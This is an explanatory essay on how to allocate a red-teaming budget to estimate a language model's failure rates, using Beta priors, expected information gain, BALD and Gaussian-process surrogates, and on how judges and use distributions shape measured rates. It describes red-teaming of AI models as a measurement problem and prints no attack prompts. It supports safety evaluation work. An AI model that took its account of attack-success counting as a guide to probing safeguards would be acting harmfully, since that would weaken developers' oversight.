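# Choosing red-team probes to learn the most about a model's failure rates

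## What a failure rate is and what a test budget can buy

Red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it misbehave. A tester sends prompts that might draw out a harmful answer, a person or another model labels the harmful answers, and the developer uses the results to repair the system or decide whether to release it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods and found engagements lasting from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some ran for a fixed number of queries, and others ran until the results stabilized.

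A probe is one test prompt sent to the model, together with the judged result of its answer. The judge is the person or model that decides whether the answer counts as a failure, and the budget is the number of probes a team can run. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies the model's release) describes two such budgets. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, worked for roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. Another, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts. Every answer takes computing time and must be judged, so even a well-funded team tests only a small fraction of what users will type. Which prompts a team should pick to learn how often the model fails depends on what "how often" means.

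### Regions, shares and rates

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a safe answer on one try and a harmful one on the next. Each prompt therefore has a probability of failure, and a single try reveals very little about it. Similar prompts can also have very different probabilities of failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a language model reworded harmful queries, and the new wordings shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

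The useful unit is a prompt region, a group of prompts that the evaluator treats as alike because they share a topic, language or style, or because they lie close together in an embedding (a numerical map that places prompts by meaning). Anthropic's harmful-request tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, which makes 112 regions if each combination counts as one. The failure rate of region *h*, written p_h, is the probability that the judge counts the model's answer as a failure when the evaluator draws a prompt at random from the region and the model answers it once.

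When a model answers each prompt several times, the failure rate per answer can differ from the rate per prompt. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points to an older Anthropic model card, for Claude 2, which reported 4 bad cases among 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and the card didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per answer, which matters to users because they receive answers.

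To get from regions to the whole, the evaluator needs a use distribution, which gives how often each kind of prompt occurs in the setting that the failure rate describes. If w_h is region *h*'s share of use, and the shares add up to 1, the overall failure rate is

R = Σ w_h p_h

A region with 2% of use and a failure rate of 30% adds 0.6 percentage points to R, as much as a region with 60% of use and a failure rate of 1%. Multiplying R by the number of queries gives the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this calculation for deployed models, with the simplifying assumption that answers are independent of each other.

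The shares have to come from the setting, not from the test itself. This is especially important when an automated red team has chosen its own prompts, because it concentrates them where failures seem likely. *CART* (2026), which presents an adaptive red-teaming system of this kind, explicitly warns that the share of tests spent on a category does not estimate how common the category is in the world.

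### One model, many rates

A model's failure rate can vary greatly with the use distribution. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements made at OpenAI of GPT-5.4 on two distributions. On Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had previously made a model misbehave, 21.0% of the model's answers in the harassment category were unsafe. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the rate was 63.4 per 100,000 of the model's turns, or about 0.06%, which is more than 300 times lower.

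Neither number is wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that error rates on its difficult test set "are not representative of average production traffic".

Results on hard prompts only loosely predict which of two models will do worse in use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the unsafe share for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the challenging set but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in production. Over 27 such comparisons, Williams and colleagues found that the challenging set got the direction of change right 16 times, which is not much better than chance. Kaur gives the general reason. If all of a model's failures are on prompts that the test almost never includes but users constantly send, the test can find no failures while the model fails most of its users, and no number of extra probes from the same test distribution is sure to reveal those failures.

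A failure rate also depends on how the model is configured, so the configuration has to be specified. Anthropic ran its harmful-request evaluation on the same model in two configurations. The model gave harmless answers 94.67% of the time through the programming interface without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places ahead of the user's words), and 99.53% of the time on the claude.ai website with one. The failure rates were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%, an elevenfold difference.

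The attack success rate, the share of a given procedure's attempts that produce a failure, is also often treated as a failure rate. It depends on the procedure as well as the model, and small choices about how results are counted can outweigh everything else. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 answers per prompt in which to find one failure, while the second had only one. A prompt that fails 1% of the time will fail at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%, so a gap that large could arise even if the attacks were equally good. The red team's instructions matter too. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they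 did not, although the templates with examples also differed in other ways.

### The judge is part of the measurement

The discussion so far has assumed that the verdict on each answer is reliable. The most direct evidence against that assumption comes from *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026), which reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to find how each defined harm. Sixty-six of the papers reported an attack success rate. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

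They then had different judges score the same answers. Two Llama models from Meta, both several years old, each answered 520 harmful requests under the same attack. Eight automated judges from the reviewed literature scored all 1,040 answers: a search for refusal phrases, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different prompts. The measured rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The first author's own labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other.

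All eight judges passed 918 of the answers as safe. Most of a well-defended model's answers to a red team are plainly safe, and those are easy to agree on. The judges split on 112 answers, which included 39 of the 48 that the human reader had marked as failures.

The choice of classifier can also reverse a conclusion. One classifier put the older model's failure rate at 4.4% and the newer one's at 1.9%, while another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. The first missed most of the newer model's failures on misinformation requests, and the second flagged some refusals as failures, apparently because they mentioned bombs. Only the second classifier's difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The threshold for counting a response as a failure also affects the rate. On one judge's five-point scale, counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only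 the top score gave 1.3%. The human labels came from a single annotator, and Wan and colleagues treat them as one explicit reference point, not as the truth.

The problem persists with newer models. *X-AgentRed* (2026), on the red teaming of personal agents, had two strong models judge the same scenarios. For the target GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 found harm in 46.0% of them and GPT-5.6 in 23.6%. The Claude judge was stricter on three of the four targets, and the exception was the only Claude model. Four targets are too few to prove favouritism, but a cautious evaluator would not use a model as the only judge of other models from the same developer.

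Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic of judge error. If the true failure rate is α, and the judge catches a share TPR of real failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of safe answers, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

If the true failure rate is 1%, and a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, the measured rate will be 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. More than two thirds of the recorded failures will be false alarms. Running more probes will make the 2.9% estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 1%. A strict judge can still be a sensible choice. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively to see a wider variety of possible problems, and some of the answers it flagged discouraged drug use but gave too much procedural detail. Such a judge measures a broader kind of failure, so that definition has to be reported with the rate.

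### Three questions for one budget

Given a use distribution and a judge, testers can use their budget to estimate the overall failure rate R, to estimate the failure rate p_h in each region, or to check whether any serious failure exists.

If a language accounts for 1% of a chatbot's use, its failure rate can move R by at most one percentage point, so an evaluator who only wants R can run few probes in it. Those failures still matter to the language's speakers, and an evaluator who wants every region's rate must probe it about as heavily as a region with fifty times the traffic. An evaluator looking for a serious failure may use the whole budget on that language if the model seems weakest there, and can stop at the first failure that reproduces.

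Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red teaming is of this last kind, an "existence proof" with no attempt at measurement. The contractor results for Claude Fable 5.1 are also of this kind. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks and no working end-to-end exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Dividing 11 by 6,500 requests would not give a failure rate, because a tester who learns from each answer does not draw prompts at random. Kaur counts a hundred probes from one expert, each shaped by the last, as one trial.

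Researchers have to choose a question before they choose a method. For example, expected information gain is the average drop in uncertainty about a chosen quantity, so a rule that picks probes by it can't be used until someone has chosen that quantity. Stratified sampling, which draws a set number of random probes from each region, can serve either of the first two questions, but the best number to draw from each region depends on the question.

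### Writing down what the evaluator believes

An evaluator usually has some reason to believe, from earlier models, earlier tests or common sense, that some regions are safer than others. A prior expresses such beliefs as a probability distribution over the possible values of p_h, and the posterior is that distribution updated with the test results.

For a rate between 0 and 1 the convenient choice is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) (1−p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). If *n* independent probes produce *k* failures, the probability of that result is proportional to p^k (1−p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two just adds the exponents, so the posterior is

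Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

with mean (a+k)/(a+b+n). The parameters behave like results already in hand, *a* failures and *b* safe answers, and their sum shows roughly how many probes the prior is worth.

Suppose an evaluator starts from Beta(1,1), which treats every rate as equally likely, and sees 3 failures in 20 probes. The posterior is Beta(4,18). Its mean is 4/22, or 18%, slightly above the observed rate of 15%, and its standard deviation falls from 29 percentage points to 8. A colleague who starts from Beta(5,95), a fairly firm expectation of 5%, ends with Beta(8,112) and a mean of 6.7% after the same 20 probes.

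The prior also keeps the estimated failure rate above zero when a test finds no failures. If a category shows none in 100,000 answers, the raw estimate is exactly zero, which hardly anyone believes. Williams and colleagues use a Beta(½,½) prior, so K failures in N answers give an estimate of (K+½)/(N+1). For this category, that is about half a failure per 100,000 answers.

The update assumes that each probe is an independent draw from its region, but test sets often break that assumption. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, used embeddings to sort the prompts of several security benchmarks into clusters and gave each cluster its own rate with a Beta(1,1) prior. Near-duplicates within a cluster added little information after the first, and standard methods overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Twenty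 probes that consist of four prompts in five wordings each should therefore change the evaluator's beliefs much less than the formula suggests. The paper's overall figure weights every cluster equally, which is reasonable for summarizing a benchmark, but the figure would equal R only if usage were spread evenly over the clusters.

### A chatbot with three regions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's use falls into three regions. Region A gets nearly all the traffic, and the evaluator's experience with similar prompts gives a prior worth about a hundred probes. Region B is smaller and is thought to fail more often, and its prior is worth about twenty probes. Region C gets almost no traffic, and the evaluator knows nothing about it, so its prior is flat. The mean of that prior is 50%, which reflects ignorance, not evidence that half the answers fail.

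| Region | Share of use (w_h) | Prior for p_h | Prior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.9% | Beta(1,99) | 1% |
| B | 5% | Beta(2,18) | 10% |
| C | 0.1% | Beta(1,1) | 50% |

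## The case for probing where an answer teaches most

If the evaluator of this chatbot can send one more probe, it could go to any of the three regions. An answer from region A will almost certainly be safe, which the evaluator already expects. An answer from region C could go either way, but hardly any user will ever ask for one. Statisticians who work on Bayesian experimental design calculate how much they would learn, on average, from each probe they could send, and they send the one with the highest figure.

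The idea dates to Lindley (1956), whose *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* used Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty to score experiments in advance, starting from what the experimenter already believes. Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach a decision. A red team that wants to know a failure rate is running this kind of experiment, where it chooses the region to probe and the judged answer is the result.

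*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) justifies using prior beliefs by comparison with the classical approach, which scores a design by its Fisher information (roughly, how precisely the data will pin down an unknown value). Fisher information usually depends on the unknown value itself. For one probe in a region with failure rate p, it equals 1/(p(1−p)), so the evaluator would have to know p to plan the test meant to estimate it. The evaluator can plug in a guess, but the plan then ignores how uncertain the guess is. A prior keeps that uncertainty in the calculation, and the evaluator updates it after each answer and uses the result to choose the next probe.

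### What one answer is worth

Let y be the judged result of one probe, 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe answer. The entropy of a belief about p, written H[p], is the average of −log₂ of its density. It is high when the belief spreads over many values and low when it concentrates on a few, and its unit is the bit. The information in a result is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. Since the evaluator doesn't yet know the result, the rule averages over both possibilities, weighted by how likely the prior makes them:

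EIG = H[p] − E_y[ H[p|y] ]

This is the expected information gain, which is the prior entropy minus the expected posterior entropy. Region C is an easy first case. Its flat prior has density 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so its entropy is 0. A failure would change the distribution to Beta(2,1), which has density 2p and entropy −0.279 bits. A safe answer would give the mirror image, Beta(1,2), which has the same entropy. Entropies of continuous quantities can be negative, and only the difference matters here. One probe in C therefore has an expected information gain of 0.279 bits.

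The gain is an average, and a particular answer can leave the evaluator less certain than before. A failure in region A would raise the standard deviation of the belief about p_A from 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points, because it would cast doubt on a rate that had looked low. Under the prior, a failure has only a 1% chance, and the much more likely safe answer would narrow the belief slightly.

Working out a posterior for every possible answer to every candidate probe gets laborious, and Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. If π is the density of the belief about p, the rule says

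π(p|y) / π(p) = P(y|p) / P(y)

Take the logarithm of both sides and average over all combinations of rate and answer. The left side becomes H[p] − E[H[p|y]], the definition above. The right side becomes

H[y] − E[ H[y|p] ]

so the two expressions are equal. H[y] is the predictive entropy, which measures how hard the answer is to predict from what the evaluator knows now. The second term measures how hard it would still be to predict, on average, if someone told the evaluator the exact failure rate. The gain is the difference, the part of the unpredictability that comes from ignorance and not from chance.

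*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) popularized this second form in machine learning, where it is called BALD. It can be computed from the current belief, without a separate update for each possible answer, and for yes-or-no results the entropies are those of a biased coin. It also gives the same value whether the evaluator describes a region by its failure rate or by its odds of failure. Entropy alone lacks this property, as Kujala (2015) notes in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*.

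With a Beta(a,b) prior, both terms have simple formulas. Let s = a + b be the sum of the parameters and m = a/s the prior mean. Then

H[y] = −m log₂ m − (1−m) log₂(1−m)

If a and b are whole numbers, and S(n) stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, the second term is

E[ H[y|p] ] = [ S(s) − m S(a) − (1−m) S(b) ] / ln 2

For region B, with its Beta(2,18) prior, S(20) is 3.598, S(2) is 1.5 and S(18) is 3.495. The bracket is 3.598 − 0.150 − 3.146, or 0.302, and dividing by ln 2 gives 0.436 bits. The predictive entropy at a mean of 10% is 0.469 bits, so the expected information from a probe in B is 0.469 − 0.436, or 0.033 bits. The same steps for A give 0.081 − 0.075, or 0.006 bits.

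### Unpredictable answers with little left to teach

We can sometimes drop the second term and send probes wherever the answer is hardest to predict. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* derives this rule, which it calls maximum entropy sampling, and sums it up as "we will learn the most by sampling where we know the least". The derivation requires the second term to be the same for every candidate, as it is when a measuring instrument has the same noise wherever it points.

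Failure rates don't meet that condition. Imagine a fourth region in which the evaluator has already judged about a thousand answers, half of them failures, so that the belief is Beta(500,500). The next answer's predictive entropy is 1 bit, exactly as in region C, but here the evaluator already knows that the model fails about half the time. One more probe would bring 0.0007 bits of information about the failure rate, nearly 400 times less than a probe in C. An evaluator who looked only at predictive entropy would have no reason to prefer C, and could keep probing the fourth region indefinitely, since its answers never become more predictable. Houlsby and colleagues describe the same problem in classification, where maximum entropy sampling keeps returning to the noisiest inputs.

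Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, had language models play 20 Questions, in which a player must identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing by asking yes-or-no questions. At each turn the program listed candidate answers that fitted the replies so far, had the model propose questions, and asked the one with the highest expected information gain. That gain is the uncertainty about the reply, called predictive entropy, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the player knew who or what the target was. They illustrate this with invented numbers for a game in which the target is a famous man. "Is this person European?" has a predictive entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the player knew who he was, so the expected gain is 0.80 bits. A question about whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has a predictive entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain,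 so the expected gain is only 0.01 bits.

Six models, all now old, played the game with 100 targets in each of the three categories. The full criterion beat predictive entropy alone in all 18 combinations of model and category, by 13 percentage points on average. For GPT-4o on celebrities, the success rate was 86% with the full criterion and 64% with entropy alone. When GPT-4o was shown the same candidate questions and asked to pick the most informative one, it found 50% of the targets. This is good evidence that the second term is worth computing, but most questions in the game have clear answers, and noise matters more when estimating a probability of failure.

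### Two targets, two orders

A probe in region C gives the most information about its own region's failure rate, followed by one in B and then one in A. But A carries almost 95% of the traffic, so an evaluator who wants to estimate the overall failure rate R should be uneasy about ranking A last.

For R, a natural measure of uncertainty is the variance of the evaluator's belief. Before the probe, the best estimate of p_h is the prior mean m. A failure would move it to (a+1)/(s+1) and a safe answer to a/(s+1). These two estimates lie 1/(s+1) apart, and they occur with probabilities m and 1−m, so the variance of the updated estimate is m(1−m)/(s+1)². By a standard identity, the law of total variance, that is also the amount by which the probe will reduce the variance of the belief about p_h on average. R weights p_h by w_h, and variances scale with the square of such a weight. If the beliefs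 about the regions are independent, as they are here, the expected fall in the variance of R is

w_h² m(1−m) / (s+1)²

For region A this is 0.949² × 0.0099 / 101², or about 8.7 × 10⁻⁷.

| Region | H[y] | E[H[y\|p]] | Information about p_h | Expected fall in the variance of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.081 bits | 0.075 bits | 0.006 bits | 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| B | 0.469 bits | 0.436 bits | 0.033 bits | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
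| C | 1.000 bits | 0.721 bits | 0.279 bits | 0.28 × 10⁻⁷ |

The second measure reverses the order. Region C is worth 46 times as much as A by the first measure but about a thirtieth as much by the second.

The order reversed because the quantity to be learned changed from each region's rate to the overall rate, not because the unit changed from bits to variance. If the evaluator uses variance for each region's own rate, leaving out the factor w_h², C still comes first and A last. Statisticians do disagree about units, and Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, observes that they have no universally agreed test of what counts as a measure of information.

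The evaluator therefore has to choose which quantity to learn about before applying the rule. Rainforth and colleagues stress that the mathematics works for almost any choice, including a parameter, the highest point of a curve, or a future prediction. A team that leaves the choice to its software will usually learn about the parameters of whatever statistical model the software uses.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, show that that default can fail badly. In their example, the user wants predictions for inputs between 0 and 1, but the rule can take measurements anywhere on the line. As the measurements spread farther away, they yield unlimited information about the model's parameters, while the information about the wanted predictions shrinks to zero. Similarly, in an experiment, larger pools of candidate inputs contained more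 oddities, the parameter rule selected them, and predictions got worse. In messy pools, the rule can do worse than picking at random. A pool of machine-written red-team prompts, many of which no user would type, looks like the kind of pool they warn about.

Their remedy is to score a probe by what it reveals about the answer to a random input from the setting that matters, which for a red team means a random prompt from the use distribution. In the three-region example this gives about 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ bits for A, 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ for B and 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ for C. The gap has almost closed, but C is still narrowly ahead, because this score weights each region by its share of use, while the variance of R weights it by the square of that share. Bringing in the use distribution therefore doesn't settle the order, because predicting the next user's answer is a different goal from estimating the average over all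 users. An evaluator who wants R has to score probes by what they reveal about R.

### Spending a whole budget

After each answer, the evaluator updates the belief, recomputes every score and chooses the next probe. Rainforth and colleagues write that this usually works better than fixing all the probes in advance, because each choice can use the results so far.

An evaluator who wants to know R starts in region A. If the first 20 answers are all safe, which has an 83% chance under the prior, A's score drops just below B's and the evaluator uses the 21st probe in B. If the first answer is a failure, A's score nearly doubles and the evaluator keeps probing A to find out how high its failure rate is.

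An evaluator who instead wants to learn each region's own rate sends the first 17 probes to C if all of C's answers are safe, and about the first 20 if half of them fail. This is sensible for someone who cares about C's few users, but it barely reduces the uncertainty about R. Even perfect knowledge of p_C would reduce the variance of R by less than 0.1%, while 20 probes in A would reduce it by an expected 15%.

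Waiting for a verdict after every probe is slow, so a red team will often want to send probes in batches. If it scores the candidates separately and takes the top 20, it counts the same information many times. Twenty probes in C, at 0.279 bits each, have scores that add up to 5.6 bits, but together they provide only 1.7 bits of information about p_C, because each answer reduces how much the others can add.

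Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score the batch as a whole. There are too many possible batches to compare, so they build one by repeatedly adding the item that most increases the joint information. They prove that this batch carries at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best possible batch. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, with three slightly altered copies of each image in the pool. Choosing the ten images with the highest separate scores did worse than choosing at random, while joint scoring still worked. On the ordinary set of digits, the classifier needed a median of 200 labelled images to reach 95% accuracy with joint scoring and 250 with separate scoring. The result with altered copies is more relevant to red teaming, given how many near-duplicates Llewellyn and colleagues found in security benchmarks. *ConBatch-BAL*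 (2025) extends joint scoring to batches with a limited budget.

Probes also differ in cost. Suppose that only a specialist can judge answers from region C, at ten times the cost of judging one from B. Per unit of cost, C's gain falls from 0.279 to 0.028 bits, below B's 0.033, so the evaluator probes B first. Kujala studies this rule, which ranks probes by expected gain divided by expected cost. If the best available ratio stays constant, no other strategy achieves a better ratio of total gain to total cost in the long run. This condition is restrictive for failure rates because the gains shrink as the evaluator learns, so Kujala also proves a result that allows for shrinking gains.

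All of these rules look only one probe ahead, so they can miss a step whose benefit comes later. For example, suppose the evaluator can pay an expert to label a few old answers to find out how often the judge raises false alarms. Before any probes have been sent, this check gives no information about the tested model's failure rates, so a rule that scores only such information gives it a zero, even though the check would make every later verdict easier to interpret. The rule will choose the check only after some verdicts are in, when knowing the judge's error rate would change how the evaluator reads them.

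Planning the whole sequence exactly is usually infeasible, because each probe multiplies the number of possible futures. Rainforth and colleagues describe training a neural network beforehand, on simulated experiments, to learn a policy that chooses each probe from the results so far. The training aims to maximise the total information from the whole budget. In their account, such policies choose better than the one-step rule and take almost no time to run. However, the simulations come from the evaluator's statistical model, so the policy can only be as good as that model.

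### The strongest claim and its price

Kujala proves that choosing each observation by one-step information gain is asymptotically optimal. As observations accumulate, the posterior narrows around the true values, and the determinant of its covariance matrix (a measure of the volume of the region that remains plausible) becomes as small as any method of choosing could make it. The rule works without looking ahead or knowing the true values in advance. If the result holds for a red team, a hand-made plan or a search guided by intuition can at best match the rule in the long run.

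It is unclear how much this result matters for someone with 300 probes, because the theorem describes a limit and doesn't give the number of observations needed to get close to it. The theorem also measures success over all the unknown values together, which for the chatbot are the three regional rates, not R.

The more serious conditions concern the evaluator's beliefs. The proof assumes that one of the candidate descriptions of the world is true and that the available probes can distinguish between the candidates. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) points out that the experimenter uses the statistical model both to choose the data and to interpret them, so a wrong model can lead the evaluator to choose the wrong probes and misinterpret the answers. Rainforth and colleagues, who advocate the approach, concede that rules of thumb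 may be better when nobody can build an accurate model.

The statistical model for the chatbot assumes that the shares of use are known, that the judge is reliable, that each probe is a random draw from its region, and that a failure in one region reveals nothing about the others. Any of these assumptions could be false. The last is the easiest to relax. *ProEval* (2026), for instance, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar prompts have similar scores, to estimate scores for untested prompts from tested ones. The priors also have to be well founded. If region A's Beta(1,99) prior reflects wishful thinking, the formula will still return 0.006 bits for a probe there, with no sign that the prior is wrong.

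Experiments suggest that the quality of the beliefs matters at least as much as the rule. In 20 Questions, Choudhury and colleagues also tried the full criterion without discarding candidates that contradicted earlier replies. GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%, below the 45% it reached with no criterion. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to give calibrated probabilities for biological hypotheses, meaning that claims it rates at 70% turn out true about 70% of the time. Choosing experiments by expected information gain under those probabilities yielded about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as asking the best frontier model to choose. Because the comparison changed both the beliefs and the rule, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the rule. But the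 two frontier models they tested, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had forecast no better overall than a constant guess of 50%, so their forecasts would have given the rule little useful information for choosing experiments.

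## How results on some prompts predict failures on others

The calculations so far have treated the regions of a chatbot's use as unrelated, but few testers would. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request in Portuguese, it will probably give one to the same request in Spanish, and an evaluator with 300 probes and many thousands of possible prompts needs to use that inference.

A surrogate model is a statistical model that takes little compute to run and is fitted to the probes so far to predict the scores of prompts that haven't been sent yet. It is usually a Gaussian process, because that gives an uncertainty for every prediction, which the rules for choosing probes require.

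### Two prompts and one probe

Let f(x) be the failure score of prompt x, from 0 for a harmless answer to 1 for the worst. A Gaussian process is a belief about the scores of all prompts at once, in which the scores of any group of prompts follow a joint normal distribution. The evaluator has to supply two things. The mean function m(x) is the score expected before any testing. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the scores of two prompts, or how strongly the evaluator expects them to rise and fall together. With prompts placed in an embedding, a simple kernel is

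k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d/ℓ)

where d is the distance between the two prompts, s is the standard deviation of a single score, and ℓ sets how far apart two prompts can be before one says little about the other.

Suppose the expected score is 0.1 everywhere and s is 0.2, so each score has a variance of 0.04. Two prompts, x₁ and x₂, are a distance d = 0.22ℓ apart, so their scores have a correlation of 0.8 and a covariance of 0.032. The noise in the judge's scores has a variance σ² of 0.01. The evaluator sends x₁, and the judge gives the answer a score y of 0.6, much worse than expected.

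The rules for updating the mean and the kernel after one probe at x₁ are

m′(x) = m(x) + [ k(x, x₁) / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²) ] · (y − m(x₁))

k′(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x, x₁) k(x₁, x′) / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)

For x₁, the new mean is 0.1 + (0.04/0.05) × 0.5 = 0.50. This is below the observed score of 0.6 because some of the difference between that score and the earlier prediction may be noise. For x₂, the new mean is 0.1 + (0.032/0.05) × 0.5 = 0.42, and the variance falls from 0.04 to 0.0195. The result on x₁ therefore changes the predicted score for x₂ from 0.10 ± 0.20 to 0.42 ± 0.14, even though nobody has sent x₂ to the model. For a second probe, the evaluator applies the same two rules, starting from the updated mean and kernel.

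The calculation assumed a correlation of 0.8 and did not test it. Most embeddings would probably place the reworded queries from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* close together, although their failure probabilities differed enormously. When prompts with nearby embeddings differ this much, the reduction in uncertainty about x₂ is unjustified.

### From single prompts to the overall rate

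The evaluator usually wants an average over the use distribution, which equals the overall failure rate R if each score is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe answer. Bayesian quadrature gets this average from the surrogate instead of from the raw results. ("Quadrature" is an old word for calculating an area.) A weighted sum of jointly normal scores is itself normal, so with M prompts drawn from the use distribution, the average has

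mean = (1/M) Σ_i m′(x_i)

variance = (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j k′(x_i, x_j)

The variance is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of prompts. These covariances matter because errors on similar prompts go in the same direction, so they don't cancel.

If we add a third prompt, x₃, that is unrelated to the other two, and all three are equally common, the average score before any testing is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.14. After the probe at x₁, the average is 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.09. This one result reduces the variance by 56%, although x₁ accounts for only a third of use.

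The natural acquisition rule is to send the probe that will reduce this variance the most. The reduction from a probe at x is

Cov(average, f(x))² / (k(x, x) + σ²)

which rewards prompts that are typical of many others. At the start, x₁ and x₂ each offer a reduction of 0.0115 and x₃ only 0.0036. Once x₁ has been answered, x₂ drops to 0.0025 and the rule moves on to x₃. Since the entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its variance, this is also the probe with the highest expected information gain about the average.

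The formula doesn't include the judge's score y, so an evaluator who fixes the kernel in advance can choose all the probes before sending the first, and run them in parallel. The drawback is that early results don't change which probes come later. With the Beta beliefs of the chatbot example, an early failure in region A was a reason to keep probing there, but under a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, that failure wouldn't affect the choice of the next prompt.

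### Mapping where the score passes a threshold

To repair a model, a developer needs to know which prompts fail, and the average is little help with that. Level-set estimation aims to identify the prompts that score at or above a threshold λ. The surrogate's probability that a prompt belongs to this set is the share of the prompt's normal distribution that lies above λ. With λ = 0.3, the estimates for the three prompts after the probe at x₁ are as follows.

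| Prompt | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Probability that the score is at least 0.3 | Reduction in the variance of the average if probed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.50 | 0.09 | 99% | 0.0013 |
| x₂ | 0.42 | 0.14 | 80% | 0.0025 |
| x₃ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 16% | 0.0036 |

Before the probe, all three prompts had a probability of 16%. The quadrature rule would now choose x₃. A level-set rule would choose x₂, which probably belongs to the set but might not. The U-function, a common rule in structural engineering, divides the distance between the predicted score and the threshold by the standard deviation and picks the prompt with the smallest result. The results are 2.2 for x₁, 0.9 for x₂ and 1.0 for x₃, so it would also choose x₂.

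The margin between x₂ and x₃ is small, and engineers have long argued about how to balance testing near the edge of a known failure region against testing unexplored areas. Moran and Morato (2025), in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis*, sort the rules for choosing the next test into two families. Pointwise rules, such as the U-function, use only the current prediction at each candidate. Look-ahead rules calculate how the whole map would change after each possible test, which takes much more computing. The standard pointwise rules did well on some of their test functions and poorly on others. The rules that met every error target explored first and shifted towards the boundary later. In one of them, the timing of the shift depends on how much the estimated failure probability still changes from one step to the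 next.

### Learning the kernel from other models

Fifteen probes are too few for an evaluator to learn both the kernel, which describes how closely prompts resemble each other, and how often the model fails on them. *ProEval*, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in April 2026, takes the kernel from earlier evaluations of other models.

If N earlier models have answered every question in a test set, the mean for a question is the share of those models that failed it. The kernel is the covariance of their results:

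k(x, x′) = [1/(N−1)] Σ_i (y_i(x) − m(x)) (y_i(x′) − m(x′))

where y_i(x) is 1 if model *i* failed question x and 0 if it didn't. Two questions count as similar if the same models fail both, whatever the wording. This is the same as assuming that the new model behaves like the average earlier model, plus some mixture of the ways in which the earlier models departed from that average. With fifteen earlier models there are at most fifteen weights in the mixture, however many questions the set contains, so a handful of answers can go a long way.

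When no model has answered the prompts yet, the kernel has to be computed from their text. *ProEval* runs each prompt through an OpenAI embedding model and assumes that prompts with similar embeddings will get similar scores. A second version first adjusts the embeddings with a small neural network, trained to maximize the likelihood of the results on older test sets. Both versions then choose prompts by the variance-reducing rule above. To find failures, *ProEval* uses a separate rule that picks the most uncertain prompts among those whose predicted score is past the threshold. This found failures faster than unguided search.

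Each score in the experiments is either 0 or 1. A normal distribution describes such data badly because it allows values below 0 and above 1, but it keeps every formula exact. The researchers also tried a Gaussian process built for yes-or-no outcomes, which needs approximations. Its estimates of the failure rate were off by 16.5 percentage points on one dataset and 5.2 on another, though the researchers had not settled how best to train it on past results.

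### What the tests measured

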